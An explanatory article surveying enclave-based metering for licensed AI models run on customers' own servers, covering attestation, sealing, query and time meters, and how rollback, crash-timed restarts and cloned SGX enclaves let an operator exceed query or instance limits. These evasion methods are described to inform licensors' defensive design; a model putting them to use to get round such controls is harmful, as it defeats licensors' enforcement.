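# Enforcing usage limits on licensed AI models with enclave metering, and the problem of cloned instances

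## Licence limits, enclaves and attestation

A company that has trained an AI model (the licensor) can let a customer (the operator) run it on the customer's own servers. The licensor sends an encrypted file containing the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that make up the model. The operator keeps the file on a server it owns and manages, and starts the model there. Each running copy that can answer queries is an instance. Suppose the licence allows four instances to run at once, but the server has room for ten.

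Enclave metering is a technical way to enforce such a limit. The licensor delivers the model with a program whose meter counts use and blocks it beyond the limit. Secure hardware in the operator's server keeps the meter's count and the model's decryption key out of the operator's reach. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by an AI security company and the developer of the Claude models, lists deployment on a customer's premises as one use of this hardware, because the customer can then run the model without holding readable weights. Secrecy alone can't limit the number of instances, because the count inside one copy doesn't show how many other copies exist.

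### What a licence can limit

Sellers of ordinary software already choose between several kinds of limit. Reprise Software's *License Models*, a guide to the company's licence-enforcement product, describes the common ones. A metered licence gives the customer an allocation, which the program uses up with each run, printed page or period of running time. A node-locked licence ties the program to one computer, usually with no limit on how many instances run there. A floating licence lets a fixed number of instances run at once anywhere on the customer's network.

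For a language model, the obvious quantities to meter are queries and tokens, the word fragments in which the model reads and writes. Each kind of limit needs different information:

| Limit on | What it restricts | Information needed to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Queries or tokens | Total use | A running total that covers every copy and survives restarts |
| Running time | Hours of service | A stored total, and a clock that the operator cannot set |
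| Devices | The machines on which the model may run | A reliable way to identify the hardware |
| Simultaneous instances | Copies running at the same moment | The number of live copies, on every machine where the model could run |

The node-locked licence that Reprise Software describes typically needs no server, because a program can read the identity of the computer it runs on. The floating licence needs a licence server, a separate program that tracks the instances in use. Standard vocabularies cover the instance limit less fully than the others. W3C's *ODRL Vocabulary & Expression 2.2*, a web standard for writing permissions in machine-readable form, has terms for the number of times someone performs an action, for elapsed and accumulated time, and for the device. Its list of limits has no term for simultaneous instances.

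Enforcing a cap on queries is a different problem from enforcing a cap on instances. If a licence grants 100,000 queries and exactly one copy runs, that copy's count equals the operator's total use, and the licensor only needs to protect the count from tampering. If the licence instead grants four instances, even a perfect count of one copy's queries does not show how many other copies are running, because that information lies outside the copy.

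The instance cap and the query cap limit different things. Four instances that run day and night may answer far more queries than the licensor intended, and a single busy instance can use up a large query allowance. However, the effect of the query cap depends on the number of copies. If each of *n* copies has its own allowance of *q* queries, the operator can obtain *n* × *q* answers in total, even if every copy counts its queries correctly. For example, ten copies with allowances of 100,000 queries each can answer a million.

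Operators can have a good practical reason to want the extra copy. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) reports tests of a 229-billion-parameter model on a server with eight graphics processors (GPUs, the chips on which most large models run). One copy running on four GPUs reached 94% of the throughput of one copy running on all eight. At that rate, two four-GPU copies would do nearly twice the work of a single eight-GPU copy on the same server, if they did not slow each other down. An instance is therefore only a rough unit of capacity, because its output depends on how much hardware it runs on.

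A related idea in AI governance is to license the chip instead of the model. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes chips that read a digital licence themselves, and divides any such scheme into licences, meters and throttling actions. The meter would track quantities such as the volume of data moving through the chip's memory. Research on AI chip licensing was still early in 2025, though Intel already sold server chips with features that customers unlock by buying a licence. Starting a program twice can duplicate a software meter but not a chip.

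### From encrypted file to running instance

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a processor feature that isolates code and data from the rest of the machine, including its operating system. Intel sells two kinds. Software Guard Extensions (SGX) protects part of an application, and the protected part is called an enclave. Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) protects a whole virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system, which is then called a confidential virtual machine. Kisand and Randmets (2025), in *An Overview of Vulnerabilities and Mitigations of Intel SGX and Intel TDX*, point out that a confidential virtual machine usually contains the Linux kernel and many everyday programs, so it has far more code in which a flaw could undo the protection and is harder to audit.

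SGX is the main example here because most published work on copying enclaves concerns it. Intel has dropped it from recent desktop processors but kept it in servers. Intel's November 2024 list of SGX processors contains only Xeon chips, its server and workstation line. The memory that enclaves can use on these chips ranges from half a gigabyte on small Xeon E models to 512 gigabytes on the Xeon 6. A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, needs about 140 gigabytes for its weights, so only the larger chips could hold it. ServeTheHome's *Intel Xeon 6+ Clearwater Forest is Out*, a hardware site's report on server chips that Intel began to ship in 2026, lists both SGX and TDX among their features.

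A licensed model is started by a small program, the loader, which runs in the enclave, decrypts the weights and answers queries. The meter belongs in this program. In the design by Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the loader contains no secrets, because the operator has the file and could find them by reverse engineering. The operator also has a reason to read the loader, to check that it does not leak the operator's queries. If the build is reproducible, each side can compile the source code and check that it gets the same program.

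The operator's system software then loads this program into protected memory. From that point, the processor blocks all other software from accessing the enclave's memory, including the operating system that loaded it. The hardware also computes a cryptographic hash of the loaded code, called a measurement, which serves as the enclave's identity. In SGX, this value is MRENCLAVE, and a second value, MRSIGNER, identifies the developer. If an operator deletes the meter from the loader and starts the altered version, the enclave still runs, but its measurement is different, so the licensor can tell the two versions apart.

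Attestation makes it possible to tell them apart remotely by providing a signed hardware report that code with a given measurement is running in a genuine TEE. *No Forking Way* (Briongos and colleagues, 2023) explains that on SGX, a special system enclave signs both identities. Kisand and Randmets add that the check covers the hardware version and its security patch level. The licensor should also check whether the enclave is running in debug mode, since a debugger can watch such an enclave from outside.

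After a successful check comes provisioning, which means sending the enclave a secret. Here the secret is the key to the weights. Anati, Gueron and colleagues (2013), in *Innovative Technology for CPU Based Attestation and Sealing*, the Intel paper that set out these functions of SGX, already treated secure delivery to a remote enclave as a critical need. Pattern Labs and Anthropic give the exchange for an AI model in four steps:

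1. The enclave opens an encrypted connection to a key service, which holds the decryption key. Ordinary programs on the operator's machine relay the traffic, because the enclave has no network link of its own.
2. The enclave sends its attestation report. The report includes a fresh public key, which the hardware's signature covers along with the rest.
3. The key service verifies the report and checks that it comes from an enclave the licensor has approved.
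4. The key service encrypts the model's key with the enclave's public key and sends it back. Only that enclave can decrypt it.

The enclave decrypts the weights, loads them, and becomes an instance.

The licensor has to keep the key service under its own control, because an operator who ran it with only software rules to protect it could change the rules and take the key. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend logging every release of the key and, for especially risky models, keeping the key service offline until an enclave needs it. They also warn that when someone finds a flaw in a loader, the licensor has to withdraw its approval of that loader's measurement, or an operator could go back to the flawed version and still receive the key. To enforce a licence limit, the licensor also has to withdraw approval of any loader with a faulty meter.

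Provisioning is the only step in this sequence that needs the licensor's cooperation, and the next function, sealing, can make even that unnecessary after the first start. An enclave's memory is lost at shutdown, so the enclave can seal its data by encrypting it for storage under a key tied to the processor and to the enclave's identity. The processor derives this key at the enclave's request, and the same request after a restart produces the same key, but only on that processor. A loader that has sealed the model's key and the meter's count can therefore resume work without contacting anyone.

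The developer chooses which identity the sealing key depends on. With MRENCLAVE, only the identical program can open the stored data. With MRSIGNER, any enclave signed by the same developer can open it on that machine. An updated loader could then continue from the previous version's count, but the developer's other signed enclaves could also use that count.

Sealed data is stored on the operator's disk. The operator cannot read it or alter it unnoticed, but can keep an old file and give it back to the enclave later, which returns the usage count to an earlier value. The usual remedy for this attack, called rollback, is a monotonic counter, which can only increase and so lets the enclave detect an outdated file. A separate weakness is that the operator can run clones, which are additional enclaves running the same code at the same time as the first. SGX does not limit the number of clones,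 and Briongos and colleagues note that all of them on one machine can open the same sealed data.

TDX has no sealing function, so a confidential virtual machine running on it must obtain its key again at each start or rely on some other protected store. Findings about sealed data on SGX therefore do not apply to TDX without adjustment.

### Models on GPUs

An SGX enclave can run a language model entirely on the main processor. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) reports full runs of Llama 2, an open model from Meta, at 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters inside both SGX and TDX. The protection reduced throughput by less than 10% and added less than 20% to response times. Many modern models, however, need GPUs or other accelerators, which are physically separate from the main processor, so the weights and queries have to leave the enclave to reach them.

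Pattern Labs and Anthropic distinguish two main arrangements. In one, the accelerator has its own TEE. It receives encrypted data, decrypts it only in its private memory, switches off its debugging features and produces its own attestation. The key service may send the key straight to the accelerator, in which case programs on the main processor pass along data they cannot read. Alternatively, a TEE on the main processor decrypts the data and re-encrypts it for the accelerator.

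The other arrangement is for accelerators that lack such features or whose features are not in use. It attaches the accelerator to the TEE on the main processor, either through hardware that lets only the TEE reach it or by treating the entire virtual machine as the TEE. Pattern Labs and Anthropic consider this not fully secure, because data travels unencrypted between the two chips and may be open to some attacks.

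Current NVIDIA hardware supports the version with two TEEs. Asad and Grunseid describe a server that combines a TDX confidential virtual machine with NVIDIA's B200 GPUs. The hardware encrypts the links between the processor and the GPUs and among the GPUs themselves. A remote party checks the reports on the virtual machine and the GPU together, and the GPU releases its session keys only once the whole chain of attestation is valid. Intel's Xeon 6 processors also include TDX Connect, a direct connection between the two TEEs, and NVIDIA planned to support the underlying standard on the B200's generation of GPUs.

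Slower performance is no longer much of an objection to enclaves. Asad and Grunseid measured a throughput loss of about 1 to 3% with well-configured serving software, and 30 to 40% with unmodified software. On the older H100 GPUs, *Confidential LLM Inference* found losses of 4 to 8%. Asad and Grunseid assumed the system was secure and tested only its performance, so their results are not evidence that the protection works.

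The arrangement with two TEEs is convenient for metering because each query is readable inside the confidential virtual machine before it goes to the GPU, so the licensor's code can count it there. But the protected unit is then a virtual machine, whereas the research on clones deals mostly with SGX enclaves. A licensor of a large model therefore has to check whether each result from that research depends on features that only SGX has.

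### What the operator controls

The security of a limit depends on what its designers assume an attacker can do. Pattern Labs and Anthropic assume an attacker with complete control of every machine in the system, including the one that hosts the enclave, and of the network and storage around it. Under this kind of licence, the operator has that control from the start because it owns the machines. It runs the operating system, starts and stops programs, decides which stored file an enclave receives when it restarts, and relays all of the enclave's network traffic.

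Most writing on confidential computing is about whether such an attacker can read the data or alter the code inside the TEE. An operator can start a fifth instance without doing either. The fifth enclave is genuine, it runs the code the licensor approved, and the weights stay secret. A system can therefore meet all its stated security goals while the operator exceeds the licence.

An operator who controls the network can also interrupt the service. This only deprives the operator of answers, unless the limit depends on contact with an outside party, such as a registry that records which instances may run. If an instance keeps running when it cannot reach the registry, the operator can escape the limit by disconnecting it, but if it stops at once, every network fault halts a service that the customer has paid for. A compromise is to give the instance a lease, which is a permission to run that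 expires unless the instance renews it.

The processor, by contrast, is assumed to be sound. For SGX and TDX, Kisand and Randmets explain, this means assuming that the hardware has no back doors and that Intel takes part in attestation honestly and has not been compromised. They add that outsiders cannot verify this because the chips' inner workings are almost entirely opaque, and that proving security would be an enormous task even with full documentation.

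Physical attacks challenge that assumption most. Intel has described SGX as protecting an enclave even from someone who snoops on the connection between processor and memory. But in its security announcement *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel acknowledged that researchers had attacked SGX with a device placed on that connection, first on its third-generation Xeon servers and then on later ones up to the Xeon 6. Intel considers physical attacks of this type out of scope. A design change that Kisand and Randmets describe may partly explain this. Older SGX processors had a dedicated encryption engine that also guarded against the physical replay of old memory contents, while recent ones use a more general technology that is not designed to stop such replay.

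A licensor has less reason to accept that exclusion than a company that rents servers in a cloud data centre, where the people who could open the case work for a provider with a reputation to protect. The licensor's model runs on a server that the operator owns and keeps on its own premises, and the operator has a financial interest in exceeding the limit. If the operator used a physical attack to extract the keys that sign attestation reports, it could pass off any program as the approved loader, collect the model's key and run the model without a meter.

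## Counting use inside one enclave

If the hardware protection holds, the meter can be very simple. *MLCapsule* (Hanzlik, Salem and colleagues, 2018) presented an early design that lets a customer run a company's model offline, on the customer's own computer, and still pay by the query. Google's image-recognition service, for example, charged $1.50 per 1,000 queries at the time. A customer who received the model file could make unlimited queries for free. Hanzlik and colleagues wanted the local copy to give the customer no more access to the model than an online service would.

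### A counter and a threshold

The models in MLCapsule are image classifiers, so one use means one classification. The licensor takes part only in the setup, which covers the first four steps:

1. The operator downloads the enclave program and an ordinary helper program that starts it and stores its files.
2. The operator starts the enclave, which sends the licensor an attestation report.
3. The licensor checks the report and sends the enclave the model's weights in encrypted form. It also sets a threshold, which is the number of classifications the operator has paid for.
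4. The enclave seals the weights, and the helper program stores the sealed file. The operator can now disconnect the machine from the network.
5. For each query, the helper program passes the input and the sealed data to the enclave, which compares its counter with the threshold.
6. If some of the allowance remains, the enclave classifies the input, raises the counter by one and returns the result. If none remains, it returns an error. The new count goes back to the disk inside the sealed data.

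The same scheme would work for a language model. One query may produce a single word or a long report, so a licensor would probably prefer to count tokens rather than queries. The enclave program can do that because it generates the tokens.

With a fixed threshold, the operator has to buy queries in blocks. Hanzlik and colleagues therefore describe a variant in which the licensor approves queries one at a time. The operator hashes the query and sends only the hash to the licensor. The licensor signs the hash, and the enclave answers the query only if it receives a valid signature for that hash. The hash function must make it infeasible to find two queries with the same hash, or one signature could authorize both. It must also discard most of the information in the query, so that the licensor learns little about it.

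In this variant, the licensor can count the signatures it issues on its own server, out of the operator's reach, but the operator needs a connection to the licensor for every new query. The privacy is also weaker than it looks, because a licensor who suspects a particular short question can hash it and compare the hashes. Unless the enclave records which signatures it has already accepted, the operator can submit the same query again without being counted again. This hardly matters for a classifier, which gives the same answer each time, but a language model that picks its words partly at random can give a different answer on every run.

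Hanzlik and colleagues also prove that an operator learns nothing about the weights beyond what queries to an online service would reveal, provided that the encryption is sound and nobody can forge an attestation report. The proof places no limit on the number of queries, so it does not show that the counter enforces one.

A program that receives every query can enforce other rules besides a limit on the total. Hanzlik and colleagues added a published detector called PRADA, which looks for query patterns typical of someone trying to train a copy of the model. PRADA compares each new query with stored earlier queries. With 3,000 stored queries, the comparison inside the enclave took 35 milliseconds for the smallest images and 2.2 seconds for the largest, compared with 2.6 and 440 milliseconds outside it.

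### What the protection costs

Enclave metering slows a model because the whole model runs under protection. Adding one to the usage count takes almost no time. In 2018, Hanzlik and colleagues measured the slowdown on a desktop computer with SGX. VGG-16, a standard image classifier, took 1,145 milliseconds per image with protection and 736 without, a slowdown of 1.55 times. The smaller MobileNet took 427 milliseconds with protection and 197 without, a slowdown of 2.16 times.

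One reason was that programs could use only about 90 megabytes of enclave memory, and a single large layer of weights took up 64. The enclave also had to hold the layer's sealed copy, and together they exceeded the limit, so the layer took a second to run. Unsealing it in two-megabyte pieces cut this to 97 milliseconds. These figures are out of date, because current server chips offer far more enclave memory and most large models run on GPUs.

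On GPUs, the throughput loss depends heavily on how busy the machine is. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, ran a small Llama model on one H100 with and without the TEE. The TEE reduced throughput by 15% when the system handled one request at a time, and by less than 3% when it handled 64 at once. *EnclaveX* (2026) likewise reports that overhead on the newer H200 is high for small batches and short inputs, and shrinks as the GPU spends more of its time computing.

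Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, found larger losses under load. They report throughput gaps of 17.7% and 21.1% for two models, calculated as a percentage of the slower, protected machine's throughput. As a percentage of the unprotected machine's throughput, the losses were 15.0% and 17.5%. The first token of an answer also took 22% and 28% longer to arrive.

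| Test | Hardware | Model size (parameters) | Throughput lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cai and colleagues | One H100 | 8 billion | 15.4% with one request at a time, 2.9% with 64 |
| Wang and colleagues | One H100 | 7 billion | 15.0% |
| Wang and colleagues | One H100 | 30 billion | 17.5% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Four B200s | 229 billion | About 1.5% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s | 229 billion | About 3% |

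Asad and Grunseid traced much of the avoidable loss to how the main processor submits work to the GPU. Each submission took about 12 microseconds longer in confidential mode. In a synthetic test, a program that made 181 separate submissions for each step of text generation ran 2.4 times slower in that mode. Bundling them into one submission reduced the slowdown to 4%. Wang and colleagues did not profile their system at this level, so it is unclear whether their higher losses have the same cause.

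They advise operators with similar single-GPU systems to reserve 15 to 25% extra capacity at first. An operator with a cap on instances cannot always add that capacity by starting another copy. Under a limit of four instances, a 15% loss on each adds up to more than half of one instance's output.

### Prepaid batches of uses

One version of MLCapsule contacts the licensor only at setup, and the other does so for every query. *SecureLease* (Kumar, Panda and Sarangi, 2022) describes a design between these extremes for ordinary software with many separately licensed add-ons.

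Kumar and colleagues started from an attack on licence checks in which the attacker runs the program on a simulated processor and forces it to continue as if the check had succeeded. Moving only the check into an enclave does not help, because the attacker can still make the code outside ignore the result. They therefore move an essential function into the enclave as well. In their example, the database program MySQL, this is the code that interprets queries, without which the database is useless. A licensed AI model meets this requirement if the program that counts its use is also the only one that can decrypt the weights.

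Each of their leases is a count that permits a fixed number of runs. They argue that a count can also represent most other licences. A 30-day trial, for example, is a counter that changes once a day.

The licensor's server grants a batch of uses to a local enclave on the operator's machine, and licensed programs on that machine get their permissions from the local enclave. Checking every run with the server would be far too slow, because one remote attestation took 3 to 4 seconds in tests. Granting uses in batches removed about 99% of the remote attestations. The local enclave and each program still have to verify each other, which took 98% of the time needed to issue a permission. Issuing ten permissions per verification made the process about ten times faster.

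The size of the batch involves a trade-off. A large batch lets the operator work offline for longer, but a crash wipes out whatever remains of it, for reasons connected with rollback. In the tests, the server started from a quarter of the machine's share of the licence. It then reduced the grant for machines that crashed often and raised it for reliable machines with poor network connections. It also kept the expected loss across all machines below a tenth of the licence:

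expected loss = Σ *g*ᵢ × (1 − *h*ᵢ)

Here *g*ᵢ is the number of uses granted to machine *i*, and 1 − *h*ᵢ is the estimated probability that the machine crashes. If a machine with a 10% chance of crashing is granted 250 uses, the expected loss is 25 uses.

### Why time is harder to count than queries

A licence that limits hours of service needs a clock, but an SGX enclave has no reliable one, as *S-FaaS* (Alder, Asokan and colleagues, 2018) explains. The processor has an instruction that returns the number of cycles since it was last reset, but privileged software outside the enclave can change the value. Intel's development kit has a trusted time function, but the request has to leave the enclave, and the operating system can delay it for as long as the machine's owner likes. The operating system can also pause an enclave at any point and resume it later without the enclave's code detecting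 the pause.

S-FaaS measures time by counting loops. One thread in the enclave does the work while a second repeats a loop that takes a known number of processor cycles, adding a tick after each pass. This timer must stop whenever the operating system pauses the working thread. During a pause, the processor saves the thread's state in a reserved area of the enclave's memory, overwriting a marker that the working thread left there. The timer runs each pass as a hardware transaction, which the processor cancels if other code changes the memory it depends on. Overwriting the marker therefore cancels the pass, and no tick is added. When the working thread resumes, a short piece of code restores the marker.

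This added 5.3% to the running time across five benchmark programs, or 6.3% with encrypted inputs and signed receipts. It also occupies a second hardware thread for each worker.

Alder and colleagues built S-FaaS for cloud services that charge customers for computing time. The machine's owner sends the bill, so it gains if the measured time is too high. The timer is therefore designed to give a lower bound on the time used. If the owner interrupts it, the timer loses ticks and the owner can bill for less. A licence that caps hours reverses this incentive, because the operator owns the machine and wants the measured time to be low. The operator can lower it by interrupting the timer, so S-FaaS as published is unsuitable for enforcing such a cap.

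VeriCount, an earlier system, overcounts use. It reads Intel's trusted time function at the start and end of each call, so time the enclave spends paused counts as use. Alder and colleagues reject it because a cloud provider could inflate the bill by pausing the enclave, but an operator trying to stay under a cap would have no reason to do that.

A meter that counts queries or tokens avoids most of these problems, because the enclave program itself produces the events it counts. The operating system can delay a query, but it cannot make the program answer one without counting it.

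### A permission for every query

*OML* (Cheng, Contente and colleagues, 2024) turns MLCapsule's signed variant into a general definition. For each query *x*, the operator sends the licensor a hash *h*(*x*). The licensor signs the hash with its secret key *k* to produce a permission *p* = σ(*h*(*x*), *k*). The model takes the query and the permission, and gives a useful answer only if they match.

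The definition leaves open how to stop the operator from removing the permission check. An operator who can read the program and the weights can delete it. Cheng and colleagues compare several remedies. Scrambling the code adds little overhead but only slows an attacker down. Computing on encrypted data gives the strongest guarantee but often makes the program 1,000 to 100,000 times slower. In the TEE version, the weights stay encrypted outside the enclave, and the program inside checks the permission before it runs the model. The same program can also limit the number of queries. Cheng and colleagues thought this version impractical for models with billions of parameters because confidential GPUs were not yet commercially available. The tests on H100 and B200 systems have made that objection out of date.

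They also give a reason to cap queries that has nothing to do with payment. Every authorised answer is a training example for someone who wants to copy the model. Suppose the queries are independent random samples, and the copier searches a class of models that includes the original. The copy then reaches an average squared error of at most ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, once the number of answers *N* satisfies

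*N* ≥ *C* × (*d* + log(1/δ)) / ε²

Here *d* measures the complexity of the class of models and *C* is a constant. Under this bound, halving the error takes four times as many answers. To prevent a copy of a given accuracy, a licensor has to keep *N* below a limit of this form. The theorem does not give the constants, so a licensor cannot use it to set the cap for a real language model. The theorem does show that *N* has to include the answers from every instance the operator runs.

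Cheng and colleagues propose OML 1.0 for immediate use. It detects violations afterwards instead of preventing them. The licensor trains the model to give known responses to a set of secret prompts. Companies that host the model agree to report every use and to deposit money as security. Testers then send the secret prompts to public services. If a service gives the known response but did not report that use, its host has broken the licence and loses its deposit. If a host fails to report a fraction α of its queries, *n* tests catch it with probability 1 − (1 − α)ⁿ. If a tenth of queries go unreported, 50 tests catch the host with a probability above 99%. The method requires that outsiders can query the model, which they usually cannot do when an operator runs it only for its own staff.

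The designs differ mainly in where they keep the count and how often they need the licensor:

| Design | What it counts | Where the count is | Contact with the licensor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold (Hanzlik and colleagues) | Classifications | Sealed file on the operator's disk | At setup |
| Signed queries (Hanzlik and colleagues; Cheng and colleagues) | Permissions issued | Licensor's server | For every new query |
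| Prepaid batches (Kumar and colleagues) | Program runs | Local enclave, with the total on the licensor's server | At each start, orderly shutdown and new batch |
| Compute metering (Alder and colleagues) | Computing time, memory and network traffic | Signed report for each call | Afterwards, for billing |

### Rollback and monotonic counters

The threshold meter needs the least contact with the licensor, but it is also the most exposed to rollback. Suppose a licence allows 1,000 queries. The operator saves a copy of the sealed file when the count is 100, uses the model until the count reaches 900, and then restarts the enclave with the old file. The file is genuine and the enclave can open it, so the count resumes at 100 with 900 queries left. The operator can therefore get 1,800 answers under a licence for 1,000, and can get more by using the same file again.

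Hanzlik and colleagues acknowledge this weakness, and point to hardware counters and to services spread over several machines as possible remedies.

*Reinforcing Secure Live Migration through Verifiable State Management* (2025) describes how the hardware remedy works on SGX. The enclave increments a monotonic counter and seals its data with the new value as a version number. After a restart, it compares the version in the file with the counter. If the meter in the example increments the counter with every query, the old file has version 100 while the counter is at 900, so the enclave detects the mismatch and stops.

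An accident can produce the same mismatch. If the power fails after the counter has gone up but before the new file reaches the disk, an honest operator is left with an outdated file. The counter also belongs to one machine, so an operator who moves the enclave to new hardware needs a safe way to transfer the counter's value. The live migration system in *Reinforcing Secure Live Migration* stops the migration if the new enclave does not load the value correctly.

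SGX's own counters also store their values in non-volatile memory, which is slow to write and wears out with use. Suppose each increment takes a tenth of a second and the memory lasts for a million writes. A meter that increments the counter for every query could then handle at most ten queries a second, and at that rate it would wear out the memory in about 28 hours. Cloud servers with SGX generally do not offer these counters.

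Confidential virtual machines, which host most large models on GPUs, have no monotonic counters either. *CVM-Store* (2026), a storage system for such machines, relies on a trusted party outside the virtual machine to confirm that data is current. That party can be an SGX enclave on the same computer or a remote service.

Researchers have built several services of this kind. *It's a Feature, Not a Bug* (2025) cites ROTE (2017), ADAM-CS (2021), Nimble (2023) and VMCaaS (2024), as well as a commercial security device from Thales with built-in monotonic counters. *Chimera* (2026), which deals with groups of servers that must agree on shared data, finds that existing trusted-counter solutions reduce either performance or availability. According to *Rollbaccine* (2025), Nimble requires developers to change their application to indicate when to make a protected copy. Rollbaccine avoids this by automatically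 copying disk writes to other machines and restoring the disk from them after a rollback. If the operator also owns those machines, the licensor has to consider what happens when the operator restarts or resets all of them together.

Confirming every change with an outside party would be slow, so CVM-Store groups changes into epochs and confirms each epoch as a whole. A crash can lose at most one epoch in its stricter mode and two in its faster mode. A database owner would rather avoid this small loss, but an operator whose usage is metered may want it because it erases part of the count. If an epoch covers 50 queries and the meter releases answers before the epoch is confirmed, the operator can obtain 49 answers, crash the machine and start again from the earlier count. The operator could repeat this to get any number of uncounted answers.

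Kumar and colleagues describe the same attack on prepaid uses. A lease allows *N* runs, and the operator starts one, then crashes the local enclave before it saves the new value, *N* − 1. If the server treats the crash as genuine and restores *N*, the operator can repeat the attack indefinitely. Their server therefore counts the whole local batch as used after any crash. An honest operator whose machine fails after 40 uses out of a batch of 250 loses the other 210.

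An orderly shutdown loses no usage records. The local enclave encrypts them with a new key and sends that key to the licensor's server, which returns it at the next start. The enclave cannot open an older copy of the records because that copy was encrypted with a different key. This protects the count from rollback without a hardware counter, as long as the operator can reach the server whenever it starts or stops the enclave.

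With such protection, a licensor can rely on the meter's count for one enclave. If the enclave runs the approved code on an uncompromised processor and its stored state is up to date, a count of 900 means that the enclave has answered 900 queries and has 100 left. However, a monotonic counter alone does not stop the operator from starting a second enclave with the same code.

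## How cloning lets one licence serve several instances

SGX sets no limit on how many enclaves with the same code can run on one machine. Only the machine's resources restrict the number, as Briongos, Karame and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Real Menace of Cloning Attacks on SGX Applications*. All the copies have the same MRENCLAVE and MRSIGNER, and Intel acknowledges that SGX has no mechanism to tell them apart.

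Clones on one machine can also open each other's sealed data. Intel (2016) confirms in an introduction to sealing for developers that this is true even of data sealed under MRENCLAVE, the stricter of the two identities. If the loader seals the model's key, the licensor may send the key only once, and every later clone on that machine can still read it from the disk.

*Rollback and Forking Detection for Trusted Execution Environments using Lightweight Collective Memory* (Brandenburger, Lorenz and colleagues, 2017) had already described this behaviour in a general model of TEEs. In this model, the server that hosts a protected program can start, stop and restart it at will, and can run several instances at once, all of which obtain the same key. A dishonest server can use this to split one service into several versions, each with its own history, which the paper calls a forking attack. Rollback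 can also cause a fork, but a server that runs several instances at once can fork the service without it.

### What SGX prevents and what it leaves open

SGX does stop one kind of copying, live cloning, which duplicates a running process along with its memory. The processor encrypts enclave memory and records which enclave each page belongs to, so the operator cannot assign one enclave's pages to another.

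Non-live cloning copies only the program and its stored data. Sealing prevents the copy from working on another machine, but nothing in SGX prevents it from working on the same machine.

| Action by the operator | Does SGX prevent it? | Result for a licensed model |
|---|---|---|
| Copying a running enclave's memory into another enclave | Yes | The operator cannot duplicate a loaded model and its key |
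| Opening sealed data on another machine | Yes | A copy on that machine needs its own key delivery |
| Starting the same program again on the same machine | No | The new enclave is genuine and has the approved measurement |
| Opening sealed data from a clone on the same machine | No | The clone can read the model's key and the stored count |

These protections give a licensor some control over the number of machines. The operator cannot obtain the key for one server and copy it to others in a data centre, because each server has to contact the key service, which can refuse. Once the loader has sealed the key on a server, however, the licensor has no chance to refuse further instances on that server. A loader that never seals the key has to request it at every start, so the licensor learns of each start, but the operator can no longer restart the model offline.

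Enclave memory sets a practical limit on how many clones one machine can run. The largest Xeon 6 chips have enough to hold the weights of three copies of a 70-billion-parameter model. Briongos and colleagues put the enclave memory of machines with several processors at up to one terabyte, enough for the weights of seven copies.

### What extra copies do to a limit

A hypothetical meter keeps its count only in the enclave and in a sealed file. The licence allows 1,000 queries and one instance. The meter works correctly, adding one for each answer and refusing the 1,001st query.

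Briongos and Soriente model an enclave as a machine that moves from one state to the next with each input:

*S*ⱼ = *F*(*S*ⱼ₋₁, *I*ⱼ)

Here *I*ⱼ is the new input, *S*ⱼ₋₁ is the state before it and *S*ⱼ is the state after it. For the imaginary meter, the state is the count and *F* adds one. A single enclave that answers three queries counts from 0 to 3. If two enclaves start from 0, and one answers two queries while the other answers one, they finish at 2 and 1. Each count is right for its own copy, but neither is the total of three answers that the operator has received.

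If *k* copies run at the same time and all start from zero, the operator can get up to 1,000 × *k* answers, and the one-instance licence yields *k* instances:

| Copies running | Final count in each copy | Most answers the operator can get | Instances, under a licence for one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1 |
| 2 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 2 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 10 |

The total is smaller if the copies start from a count above zero. If four copies all start from 400, each has 600 queries left, and the operator gets 400 + 4 × 600 = 2,800 answers. The operator exceeds the instance limit as soon as the second copy starts, regardless of the count.

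Without rollback, a fork can occur only if the copies run at the same time. Briongos and Soriente point out that if a monotonic counter rules out older files, an enclave started after the first has saved its state continues from that state. The counter does not reliably protect against copies that run at the same time because, as Kisand and Randmets note, a forked enclave can take its counter through the same values as the original.

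Cloning raises the operator's allowance but not its computing power, since all the copies share one machine. Under a query cap, even slow copies are worth having because each allows another 1,000 queries. Under an instance cap, an extra copy is useful only if the first leaves capacity idle. That was the case on the eight-GPU server described earlier, where a copy on four GPUs did almost as much work as a copy on eight.

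Cloning multiplies the usage limit only where each copy keeps its own count. In designs where the licensor signs every new query, the licensor's total does not depend on how many copies are running. But that total does not show the number of copies, so these designs do not enforce a cap on instances.

The messaging service Signal faced the same problem when it designed a limit on password guesses. *Technology Preview for secure value recovery* (jlund, 2019), a post on Signal's blog, describes enclaves that hold part of the key to a user's backed-up data. An enclave releases its part only to someone with the right password or PIN, and stops accepting guesses after a set number of wrong ones. Because a server can fail, the service has to copy the data to other enclaves. With a simple copying scheme, a malicious operator could run 1,000 isolated replicas, each with its own guess count, and turn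 10 guesses into 10,000.

Signal's enclaves keep this data in memory and never write it to disk, so the weakness did not come from sealing. Any method of giving a second enclave the secret and a separate allowance has the same effect. Signal responded by making the enclaves in a group agree on the guess count through a consensus protocol.

Users of a service can sometimes detect a fork themselves. Brandenburger and colleagues built a protocol in which each client keeps a small record of the service's history. Once the server has shown two clients different histories, it cannot merge those histories without revealing the inconsistency. This works for clients who trust each other and want to catch a dishonest server. It does little for a licensor, because the people who query the model are usually the operator's own staff or customers, and they get a good answer from any copy.

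### A survey of 72 applications

Briongos and Soriente first published a survey of this weakness in *No Forking Way*, and the 2026 paper gives the same counts with a fuller account of the method. The researchers took their sample from two curated lists of SGX papers and software projects. The categories they considered contained 148 projects, and they excluded the 55 that had no proper design documentation. They also excluded libraries, frameworks and attacks, because cloning requires a concrete enclave to copy.

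For each of the remaining 72 applications, they studied the published description and, where they could, the source code. They rated an application as open to an attack only if someone could exploit the enclave's state in a meaningful way. Disrupting the service did not count. They also implemented one attack, against an open-source application. Of the 72 applications, 42 had no complete open-source implementation, so many of the ratings depend on the accuracy of the published descriptions.

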